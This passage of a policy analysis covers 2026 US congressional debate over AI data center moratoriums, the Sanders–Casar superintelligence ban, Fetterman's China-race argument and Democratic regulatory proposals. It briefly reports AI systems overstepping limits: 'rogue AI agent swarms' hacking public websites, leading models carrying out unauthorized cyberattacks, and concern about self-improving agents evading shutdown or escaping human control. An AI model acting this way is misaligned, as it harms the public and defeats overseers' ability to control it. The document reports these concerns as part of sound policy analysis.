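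On September 3 he announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to make such a pause compulsory and to ban superintelligence permanently. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The two men unveiled the bill on September 23. It differs from the March bill in nearly every respect:

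| | March data center bill | September superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing other advanced AI |
| For how long | Until Congress enacts the safeguards and ends the halt | Permanently for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place |
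| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company |
| Other countries | No AI hardware for countries without comparable laws | International agreements, supported by measures such as export controls |

The September pause would be easier to lift than the construction halt, because lifting it depends on a working regulator and not on a settlement about jobs, wealth and utility bills. But it would immediately stop companies from training more advanced models, while a construction halt would slow AI gradually as companies ran short of compute. Anyone who fears a Chinese lead therefore has more reason to object to the September bill, even though it would let companies keep building data centers and running their existing models.

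*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence surprisingly broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover some models already on sale in 2026. A second definition, which covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", is closer to what Sanders says he fears.

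Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that one of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome on the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The endorsers are too few to represent the industry's workforce, but they show that some people who know the technology well have this fear.

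On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". His declaration had no legal force, since only a president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He was speaking in support of the September bill. The title of his prepared remarks, as listed by Targeted News Service, included a demand for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, but did not mention a construction halt. In March he had presented extinction as one danger among several, but he now centered his case on human survival, as *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported beforehand.

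Sanders conceded in the speech that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Fetterman could say the same about falling behind China, so the appeal to caution does not settle their disagreement. Sanders also said that AI could benefit humanity under proper oversight, so "anti-AI" describes his position only loosely.

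Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in 2027, after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Gioino expects him to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which has not moved it since September. Trump, who has resisted calls for stronger oversight of AI, could veto it.

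## The case that a pause would serve China

Most of Fetterman's posts on AI and China are only a sentence or two long. Together with his longer statements, they amount to an argument in five steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. The country that leads in AI will set the rules that others live by.
3. Leading takes a great deal of compute, which America must build for itself.
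4. A halt to data center construction would bind the United States but not China.
5. A halt would therefore help China to lead.

The first step appears in an October article by Fetterman and Dave McCormick, which listed "the inevitability of the AI revolution" among three "inescapable realities", the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported. The second comes from an August post about Sanders's proposed pause on AI, quoted in Fox News' *Fetterman aligns with Trump on AI push* (2026): "America must lead in the development of AI, otherwise we live under China's rules." The third is less explicit, but it would explain why he keeps mentioning AI's "chassis" and "energy dominance". He doesn't state the fourth, probably because it seems obvious that Congress cannot stop construction in China.

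All five steps are factual claims or predictions, so they don't establish what the United States should do without a value judgment. Fetterman supplied one in the same August post: "That must not happen." Few members of Congress want to live under China's rules. They disagree much more about how much danger Americans should accept to avoid it, and how much of a burden to place on people living near data centers.

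### How much each step can bear

The first step could mean that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, which is easy to believe, or that it will arrive at about the same time whatever the United States does. The second claim is doubtful because other developers learn from American companies. McCormick himself complained in a speech of "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's stronger one (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address*, 2026). If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, an American slowdown would slow them as well. They would still catch up somewhat with the slower American companies, but copying alone would not put them ahead.

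Fetterman compared AI to the Manhattan Project at the Pittsburgh summit in September and again in the October article, and the comparison is relevant to the second step. He and McCormick warned that if the United States ceded leadership to China, "we risk surrendering our way of life." The atomic bomb gave the United States enormous power, but being first did not let it write the rules alone. Its monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and in those years it failed to get the Soviet Union to agree to its plan for international control of atomic energy. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, with the support of both superpowers.

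The comparison also shows that a country can overestimate its rivals. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but German scientists turned out to be nowhere near building one. Still, a defender of Fetterman's argument could say that a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in bombs. A good enough AI model, unlike a bomb, can help build its successor, so a small lead might grow.

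It is also unclear what living under "China's rules" would involve. McCormick predicts that a victorious China would gain "military, economic, and technological supremacy", which suggests coercion. A milder possibility is that people around the world would use Chinese models and get answers that the Chinese Communist Party finds acceptable. The Bloomberg analysis that Fetterman shared in August described a narrowing American lead and Chinese companies putting advanced models to use faster. If influence comes from use, even the company with the best model needs enough computers to serve many customers, which gives Fetterman another reason to want data centers.

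The third step of the argument depends on construction. McCormick said, "To win the AI race, we must build more compute." An American company that could not build in Pennsylvania might build in Canada instead, and its data center would still be American in the sense that probably matters most to Fetterman. But the export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would largely prevent this, so the third step is more convincing against their bill than against a halt on construction alone.

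The conclusion also depends on how far ahead the United States is, which the five steps leave out. A June 2026 interview with Fetterman and McCormick on the podcast *All-In* included a claim that the American lead was six to eight months. If so, American companies would lose the lead if a halt set them back by a year, but not if it set them back by a month. The setback could be much shorter than the halt, because companies would keep their existing data centers and could go on improving their algorithms.

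The same interview included a remark about "Luddites". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and their name is now an insult for opponents of technology. The insult fits people who fear for their jobs better than people who fear that AI will become too capable for humans to control.

### The rules Fetterman would accept

Fetterman and McCormick published the October article, "How to Regulate AI", in The Free Press. Earlier that week Trump had hosted an AI summit at the White House, where the participants agreed to a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews of new models. The senators called the accord a "positive starting point" and said that more would be required. They compared the rules they wanted to the equipment of a safe car, which needs a gas pedal, a brake and seat belts. Their proposals, as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette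 described them, included:

- **Children:** national safeguards to prevent AI from exploiting children, such as minimum ages for using it.
- **Workers:** training and skills for an economy with AI. The senators wrote that early data suggest AI creates jobs, especially blue-collar ones, but that the country "must stay vigilant".
- **Wealth:** an ownership stake for all Americans in the financial gains from AI.

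Setting a minimum age and retraining electricians hardly affect how fast a company can train its next model, so Fetterman can support both without weakening his argument about China.

The ownership stake is more surprising, because the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also requires that the public share in AI companies' wealth. The two sides would probably do this very differently. In July McCormick said that Sanders wanted to seize half of the industry's equity, and that this would "cripple the engine of American prosperity". McCormick preferred voluntary investment, and cited Invest America accounts and tax credits for school choice as models. "Ownership stake" could describe either approach. Whichever one Fetterman prefers, he doesn't want to delay data centers until it is in place.

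The third of the senators' "inescapable realities" was "the limits of our understanding of the technology", a noticeable change of tone for Fetterman, who had dismissed "AI doomsdaying" less than six weeks earlier. Because of those same limits, Sanders would have companies stop building until somebody understands the technology well enough. Fetterman and McCormick want to assess the risks while companies keep building, which works only if the dangers appear early enough for the government to respond.

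Fetterman's legislative record is less informative than the article. His bill with Katie Britt concerns warnings on social media, not AI. In July, McCormick named three AI-related bills and called each his own. They would block Chinese access to advanced chips through cloud services, speed up permits for infrastructure, and promote more efficient cooling for data centers. Writing an article with McCormick doesn't commit Fetterman to any of them.

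### McCormick's fuller version

McCormick gave his speech on July 29 at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. He said the United States was in "an existential race with Communist China", but he was less dismissive of the other side than Fetterman is in his posts. He called himself neither an optimist nor a pessimist about AI, and said he did not understand it as well as he should. He recalled the carpet mill that had employed 2,000 people in his hometown, Bloomsburg, before globalization, and said fear of AI in such places was "rooted in memory".

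He gave more detail on safety than the newspaper's account of the October article did. He wanted reviews of AI models to be "swift and light", except for models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which would get "extraordinary scrutiny". He suggested a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. He said a comprehensive rulebook for AI would be "a fool's errand".

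He favored building faster at home and denying China "our most advanced tools". These aims are compatible, but his support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, conflicts with the second because Chinese companies can download them too. McCormick might answer that other countries will otherwise build on Chinese open-weight models, but that would mean the United States has to give away some of its technology to lead.

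McCormick also put much of the blame for local opposition on the industry. According to his office, he said developers had bought land through shell companies and "arrived at hearings with lawyers instead of answers". He proposed a covenant with communities under which developers would pay for their own power and transmission lines, protect land and water, hire locally, and publish their plans for power, water and taxes while residents could still change them. He called the choice between a moratorium and an uncontrolled buildout false.

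This covenant resembles several conditions in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Both would protect households from higher electricity bills, and both oppose special tax treatment. But McCormick would rely largely on agreements between companies and communities, and he warned that officials who "reflexively reject" data centers would lose investment and jobs. The bill would impose its conditions through federal law and give affected communities the power to refuse data centers.

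### A Democratic version and the White House's

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made the China argument before Fetterman coined his slogan. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, which Liccardo's office published on February 9, 2026, responds to Sanders's call for a moratorium in two sentences that closely match the first two steps of Fetterman's argument. Liccardo wrote that no amount of regulation would stop AI development, and that slowing innovation would "ensure that China writes the rules for the next century." The two claims are consistent because regulation could slow AI in the United States without stopping it worldwide.

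Liccardo also distanced himself from Trump, whose approach he called "all-gas". He wanted to use the building boom to get policies he thought the country had needed long before ChatGPT. He argued that AI companies want speed most, so Congress could create a single permitting process for data centers on terms that protect local ratepayers, and fast-track companies that build their own small power grids or pay for improvements to the public one. It could also offer tax credits to employers who work with universities, unions or high schools to train workers.

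Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to apply the same pressure by holding up construction, whereas Liccardo would let companies build sooner if they met certain terms. His approach would set the United States back less in a race with China. But it would also protect the public less if companies accepted ordinary delays rather than meet the terms, or if Congress made the terms too weak.

In a second op-ed, in May, Liccardo extended the China argument from moratoriums to heavy regulation, whereas Fetterman in March had used it only against the moratorium. Liccardo warned that excessive rules "would hand China the keys to the 21st century", according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. He also doubted that traditional regulation could contain AI's risks, because neural networks are so hard to interpret, and proposed what he called a referee instead of a regulator.

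The Trump administration has used the argument most widely. In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, told a Pittsburgh summit that AI would create at least as many jobs as it disrupted if the United States won the race for dominance. He compared AI to the automobile, which led to highway businesses such as McDonald's and even to NASCAR, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. Sacks thus presented winning the race as an answer to worries about jobs too, though a company can lay off workers as easily in a country that leads in AI as in one that trails.

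Fetterman voted against the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, though its supporters also invoked China. He and the administration both want to beat China but have disagreed about which laws stand in the way. By the fall of 2026 they had moved somewhat closer. The administration had accepted safety reviews, though only voluntary ones, and Fetterman had praised them as a start.

### What "China-first" adds

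People can support a halt without wanting to help China, even if a halt would help China. If Pennsylvania closed a steel mill for poisoning a river, Chinese steelmakers would gain some business, but nobody would conclude that the state had acted for their sake. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez object to job losses, higher electric bills and dangerous models, and they could object to them even if China had no AI industry. The label "China-first" implies that they rank China's interests above their own country's, but none of the five steps supports that.

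McCormick comes close to the same insinuation when he says that people who predict mass unemployment "sometimes seem to root against America". He is more careful about foreign influence, saying that Americans should "pay attention" when a rival tells them not to build something it is hurrying to build itself. That is a good reason to check the rival's claims, but it can't show that they are false, because a data center's effect on its neighbors' electric bills doesn't depend on who brings it up.

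Fetterman's defenders could reply that motives hardly matter, because voters live with a law's effects and a law could lose the American lead in AI without anyone intending it. This is a fair defense of the argument, but it drops the accusation about Democrats' motives, which makes the slogan memorable.

Almost any burden on American AI companies helps Chinese ones a little. A minimum age reduces their number of customers, paying for their own power lines costs them money, and a safety review slows them down. Fetterman or his allies accept all three, so they must think that some benefits are worth a small gain for China. Their objection to a moratorium must be that China's gain would be large and that the benefits would not make up for it. The term "China-first" doesn't distinguish between large and small gains, so it could be used against any safety rule that burdens American companies.

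Senator Mark Warner, who called the moratorium idiocy in March, holds about the same position as Fetterman did that month. In September he argued that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). Their position is coherent, but it needs an estimate of how much each rule would slow American companies.

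Other critics distrust the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story benefits the technology executives who tell it. One of its examples is Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Another is the investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay against safety regulation called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI.

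In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) dismisses the China argument as a "canard", or false story. He is just as suspicious of AI executives' warnings of catastrophe, which he regards as misdirection. His skepticism therefore also weakens Sanders's case, which relies on those warnings. The executives' interests are a good reason not to take their word for the size of China's threat, but the threat may still be real.

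### What the argument implies about a joint pause

The fourth step in Fetterman's argument is that a halt would bind only the United States, so his objection would not apply to a halt that also bound China. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who took part in Sanders's April panel, has called the race "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by competing but both would gain by cooperating. "Neither one of us wants to be the first to hit the brakes," he told the Daily Caller News Foundation.

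The table below illustrates the dilemma with made-up scores. The first number in each cell is the United States' result and the second is China's. Higher scores are better, and only their order matters.

| | China builds | China pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States builds** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **United States pauses** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If China builds, the United States scores 2 by building and 1 by pausing. If China pauses, the United States scores 4 by building and 3 by pausing. Building is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both build and score 2, although each would score 3 if both paused. On these scores, Fetterman is right that the United States does worse by pausing while China builds. Tegmark's remedy is an agreement under which both pause. He considers limits in one country politically unpalatable and cites Cold War arms control as a precedent for a mutual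 deal.

Defenders of Fetterman's position can dispute the scores. Someone who expects AI to bring great benefits and little danger would rather see both countries build than both pause, so they would face no dilemma. Defenders could also argue that AI is inevitable, but this counts against a joint pause only if it means that no agreement could hold. If it means that somebody will build AI eventually, an agreement might still delay it.

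If Sanders is right that nobody could control a powerful enough AI, the scores would change in the other direction, because the United States would lose little by pausing alone. But pausing alone would also do little good unless it slowed the race or persuaded China to join.

The practical obstacle to a joint pause is trust, since either government might agree to stop and then continue in secret. A construction halt would be easier to check than a ban on training certain models, because large data centers are hard to hide from satellites. Defenders of continued building can also argue that a country bargains best while it is ahead, and that the United States would give away its main concession by stopping first. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would keep some leverage through its export ban, and Congress could end the halt if China refused to cooperate.

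An agreement need not cover all of AI. The day before Fetterman spoke at the Pittsburgh summit, Governor Shapiro said there that the United States should push China for "practical guardrails" (Koscinski and Potter, 2026, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*). Such guardrails would regulate AI in both countries without halting its development.

Beall (2025), testifying before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said the United States was in two AI races with China. He described the first as a contest for commercial dominance that would bring an economic, military and geopolitical edge. A government could compete hard in that race and still agree with its rival that neither will build an AI nobody can control. Fetterman could support such an agreement without giving up any of his five steps, and most of the data centers he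 wants could still be built.

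## Where other Democrats stand on AI

Fetterman's "anti-AI" label fits Democratic voters better than Democrats in Congress. In an August 2026 poll, 77% of Pennsylvania's Democratic voters opposed building data centers for AI. By December, only a minority of congressional Democrats had publicly called for a pause, and both senators competing to lead the party in the Senate were proposing regulation instead. But that minority has grown since Fetterman complained in May and now includes a prominent senator from outside the party's left.

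### The Democrats who want a pause

Even the five progressives whom Axios profiled in May as the core of the Democratic resistance to AI did not agree on a moratorium on data centers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted one. Representative Ro Khanna of California called data centers largely "extractive" but did not call for a moratorium, which Axios described as his biggest break from Sanders. In response to automation, he proposed hiring a million Americans for public works and technical training. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and had opened investigations into their effect on electricity bills. Graham Platner, then running for the Senate in Maine, had not yet released an AI policy.

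A tax might discourage some construction, but a company could pay it and keep building. So in May only two of the five clearly supported what Fetterman was attacking. The House version of their bill had 15 sponsors by the end of August, roughly 7% of House Democrats. The bill probably has more support than that, since members often vote for bills they never sponsored, but it is far from being the party's position.

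On December 6, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models and building new data centers, and for a stop to sales of powerful chips to China. She had not called for any of these measures before, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Slotkin, a former CIA analyst who won her seat in 2024 while Trump carried her state, presented the pause as a matter of national security. She also proposed a bipartisan joint congressional committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

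"China-first" is an awkward label for Slotkin's plan, because she would try to hold China back while American companies wait. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also restrict exports, but not mainly to keep a lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made an argument somewhat like Slotkin's. He thought a pause that included China was unlikely, and meanwhile wanted chip controls and better security at AI companies to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies" (quoted in Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). However, he would use regulation to pace development, while Slotkin wants it to stop now.

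Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert formerly at Walmart, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government had any legal mechanism to mandate an industry-wide pause. Congress could create one by passing a law, as Sanders has proposed, but a president acting alone might struggle to impose a pause.

### Rules without a pause

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants the United States to win the AI race and to regulate AI companies. At a business conference in November, he said American frontier AI should be the best in the world because it could "dominate the globe", according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). He was uncomfortable about sharing American technology with China "at any level". He also said AI needed fundamental safeguards, pointing out that the government already regulates nuclear weapons and regulates airplanes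 before they enter service.

Three days later he wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for majority leader. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked the next leader to have a plan for regulating AI ready on the first day. He wanted independent evaluations of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable, but he did not ask for a pause.

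Hickenlooper did, however, want the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human direction. Such a ban would stop only one line of research, so it falls between a guardrail and a pause. It could also affect a race with China more than most guardrails would, because if it bound only American companies, they would lose their best chance of widening a small lead. He may want something milder than a full ban, since at the conference he questioned only "unlimited" self-improvement.

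Mark Warner also supports AI safety rules and is determined to stay ahead of China. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted that when he made that case in September, AI researchers had been resigning over safety and some industry leaders were asking for stronger oversight. Fetterman's position in March was close to Warner's and Hickenlooper's. The main difference is that Hickenlooper has named some of the guardrails he wants for the most advanced models.

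Several House Democrats take a similar view. Representative Ted Lieu of California has a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems so that a person could shut them down. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, are also starting a House caucus on AI safety. Whitesides said that people in Washington too often frame the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and called that "a false choice".

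### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

The most demanding of these proposals may be a bill from Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They introduced it in September 2025 as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion fragments of text, would just cross that line. The main provisions are:

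- **Taking part:** developers of such systems would have to join the program and, on request, give the department material such as code, training data and the model's parameters.
- **Release:** a developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.
- **Testing:** the department would examine how likely a system is to escape human control or help somebody build weapons, partly by having testers attack it as an adversary would.
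- **Later rules:** within about a year, the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would make testing compulsory but would not require models to pass. A company that cooperated could apparently release a model that had done badly, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules. The bill also would not stop anyone from building a data center or training a larger model. At the minimum rate, the fine for refusing to comply for a year would be $365 million, which is modest by the industry's standards.

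The bill goes well beyond the voluntary safety reviews that Fetterman and McCormick welcomed in October 2026 as a start. Making those reviews compulsory would be an obvious next step, and it would delay American companies only for as long as the tests take.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Several other bipartisan efforts had begun or been revived in the previous week, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence.

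Republicans also disagree with one another. Hawley and Moran want limits on AI, as does Jay Obernolte, who leads the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would do nothing before the election. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, said in a post on X quoted by Newsweek that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws meant to regulate them, and that he doubted Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

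These Republicans matter to Democrats because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If all 55 members of the new Democratic majority supported an AI bill, they would still need five Republicans, or six if Fetterman voted no. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Enforcing existing law

Some critics on the left doubt that Congress needs sweeping new AI laws. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They thought mass panic was the worst possible setting for making policy. Their article appeared in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, soon after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

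Wimbish and Dayen were especially suspicious of Amodei's suggestion that the biggest AI companies should be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. Competitors who agree to limit output may be forming a cartel, which antitrust law already forbids. They also suspected that the companies had financial reasons to slow down, because they were spending investors' money so fast.

Existing law is a reasonable answer to overcharging, fraud or collusion, but a weaker one to the danger that worries Hawley and Blumenthal. It mostly punishes harm after it has happened, and no federal statute requires developers to submit a new model for testing before release. Among prominent Democrats, Warren is probably closest to this position, since her investigations of electricity bills need no new law, but she also wants a new tax. Wimbish and Dayen distrust AI companies intensely without believing the companies' warnings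 about extinction.

### Building faster

Some Democrats want to help the industry build if it meets certain conditions. Sam Liccardo has offered faster permits to companies that protect ratepayers. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which came before the full Senate in November 2026, would speed up approval of energy projects and make data centers pay for the grid upgrades that serve them. Hickenlooper supports it and said the cost of new power lines and substations would be "completely borne by the data center".

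Trump endorsed the bill, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating it, Gioino reported. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 20 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus must have voted yes. Those members may still oppose the bill itself, and some may have cared more about wind and solar power, which the bill would put on an equal footing with natural gas. But electricity is one of the main limits on data center growth, and the bill could loosen that limit. A party set on stopping AI would probably not have supplied so many votes to debate it.

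Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy into one large data center bill in the next House. Whether the bill slowed construction would depend on how much it cost builders to comply.

### The orders in New York and Pennsylvania

Democratic governors have gone further than Democrats in Congress, partly because a governor can direct the agencies that issue state permits without needing 60 votes in the Senate. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a pause on data centers, and Fetterman attacked the pause on X. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania issued an order on August 18 that put a range of restrictions on new projects, but developers that meet the conditions can still build.

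The China objection is weaker against either order than against a national moratorium. A company that cannot build in New York can build in Ohio or Texas instead, so the United States may lose little computing power. The loss would be larger if many large states paused at once, or if the next best sites had less electricity to spare. Pennsylvania has plenty of spare electricity, so Fetterman has more reason to worry about restrictions in his own state than about a pause in New York.

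In June 2025 Shapiro celebrated Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania. By the following August he was backing away from the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *John Fetterman backs Donald Trump on data centers*. He and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, were by then running ads accusing each other of being too friendly to the industry. Shapiro won reelection easily, so the issue can't have hurt him much, though he was a strong favorite anyway.

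Other Democratic governors have focused on AI models and jobs. In May, according to Axios, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois was about to sign a major AI safety bill. Gavin Newsom of California had issued an executive order on AI that disappointed labor organizations, which wanted more than a study of AI's effects on workers.

### What the voters want

The best evidence on Pennsylvania is a poll by the Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University, released in the last week of August. Six in ten likely voters opposed building data centers to support AI. Democrats were the most opposed, at 77%. If Democrats made up about two-fifths of the sample, close to half of all other voters must have been opposed too, so Fetterman disagrees with much of his state, not only his party.

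People can oppose a data center without opposing AI. They may use a chatbot every day but not want to live beside the computers that run it, or pay more for electricity because of them. The poll results don't measure how many of the opponents would support a national moratorium, which would stop construction even in communities that welcome it.

Support for regulation is even broader. In a national Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December, 91% of Americans said the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. Even if the other 9% were all Republicans, a clear majority of Republicans would still have wanted guardrails. Nearly everyone supports guardrails, so supporting them can't mark a politician as "anti-AI". They are easy to support because "guardrails" can mean anything from a minimum age for chatbots to a federal veto over new models. In the same poll, 74% said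 they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The last figure comes closest to measuring hostility to AI itself, and it covers the whole country rather than one party.

By early summer, members of Congress were responding to pressure from voters over AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were introducing bills to regulate AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls from the November midterms in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of these voters may have wanted more data centers, but given the other polls, probably not many did.

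### The party after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Van Hollen, a Maryland senator, announced on November 12 that he would challenge Schumer. At a news conference on AI a week later, he called for mandatory safeguards and for making companies liable for harm their products cause. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reported that he also wanted to change Senate procedures that let powerful companies stall legislation indefinitely. He said "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI.

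Van Hollen gave more detail in a reply to Hickenlooper's letter, which Giella (2026) describes in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, tighten export controls, and prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents evade shutdown. He would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Like Hickenlooper, he did not propose a general pause. Sanders and Slotkin have still endorsed him, so the Democrats who want a pause are willing to work with a leader who offers only strict regulation.

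Schumer's position is less clear. His spokesperson told Giella that Senate Democrats would make AI a top priority and address its serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation", a phrase consistent with Fetterman's own position. Hickok and Rotenberg criticize Schumer less for his aims than for holding much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023, when he was majority leader. One count in late November had 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three opposed to Schumer who hadn't chosen an alternative, and about 31 undecided or silent.

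Much of the immediate argument was about how Congress should organize its work on AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the new Congress. Hickenlooper wanted the Senate to consider a special committee on AI, an idea that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had raised in September, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Van Hollen and Slotkin preferred a joint committee with the House. A new committee could build expertise that Congress badly lacks, but it could also let members appear active without voting on anything.

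By December the party was more worried about AI than it had been in May, and it had more reason to be. The most capable models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) noted. Fetterman's "anti-AI" charge was a big exaggeration when he made it, but it is a smaller one now that Slotkin is calling for a pause and Hickenlooper and Van Hollen are open to banning a kind of research the leading companies are pursuing.

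### Fetterman's own standing

Fetterman's position on data centers probably hasn't helped him with Democrats, but his standing had collapsed for other reasons. In the August poll, 69% of Pennsylvania's Democratic voters viewed him unfavorably, and two-thirds of likely Democratic voters thought he supported Trump too often. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in *Poll* (2026) that three in four would not vote for him if he were up for reelection this year. The Inquirer published most of these results the same week he posted about "AI doomsdaying", and before he endorsed Trump's call to "let Data Reign", so those posts can't explain them.

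In an earlier poll, in July, 57% of Pennsylvania Democrats and 55% of Republicans thought Fetterman should join the Republican Party (Rowe, 2026, *Pennsylvania voters say Fetterman should ditch Democratic party*). At about that time, he set up a joint fundraising committee with McCormick, which is very unusual for senators of opposing parties.

In September Fetterman appeared by video at the Republican convention in Dallas, where he introduced McCormick, praised him and Trump for helping the American steel industry, and distanced himself from socialism on the Democratic left. The video was about steel, not AI, though he and McCormick also work together on AI. He said afterward that he was not switching parties. Axios' *Fetterman praises Trump in bombshell GOP convention video* named Israel and his friendliness to Trump as the sharpest causes of his rift with Democrats, and reported that many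 Pennsylvania operatives in both parties saw no way for him to survive a Democratic primary in 2028.

Fetterman's ratings stayed low through the fall. In September, 42% of likely voters viewed him favorably and 47% unfavorably (Goddard, *Fetterman’s Approval Upside Down in Pennsylvania*, 2026). In October, a Quinnipiac poll found that only 13% of Pennsylvania Democrats viewed him favorably, against 72% of Republicans (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *Pennsylvania Poll*, 2026). That month Trump openly urged him to become a Republican (ABC News, *Trump urges Sen. John Fetterman to switch parties and become a Republican*, 2026). By November, 37% of registered voters approved of him and 61% disapproved (Political Wire, *John Fetterman Deeply Underwater in Pennsylvania*, 2026). The September and November polls asked different questions of different groups, so the real decline may be smaller than it looks.

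None of these results isolates the effect of AI, but Hickenlooper offers a rough comparison. He also wants to beat China and supports a bill to speed up energy projects, yet he won reelection in November by 61% to 35%. Colorado leans more Democratic than Pennsylvania, but his example suggests that a Democrat can favor building AI without losing the party's support, at least if he also talks about its dangers and votes with his colleagues on most other issues.

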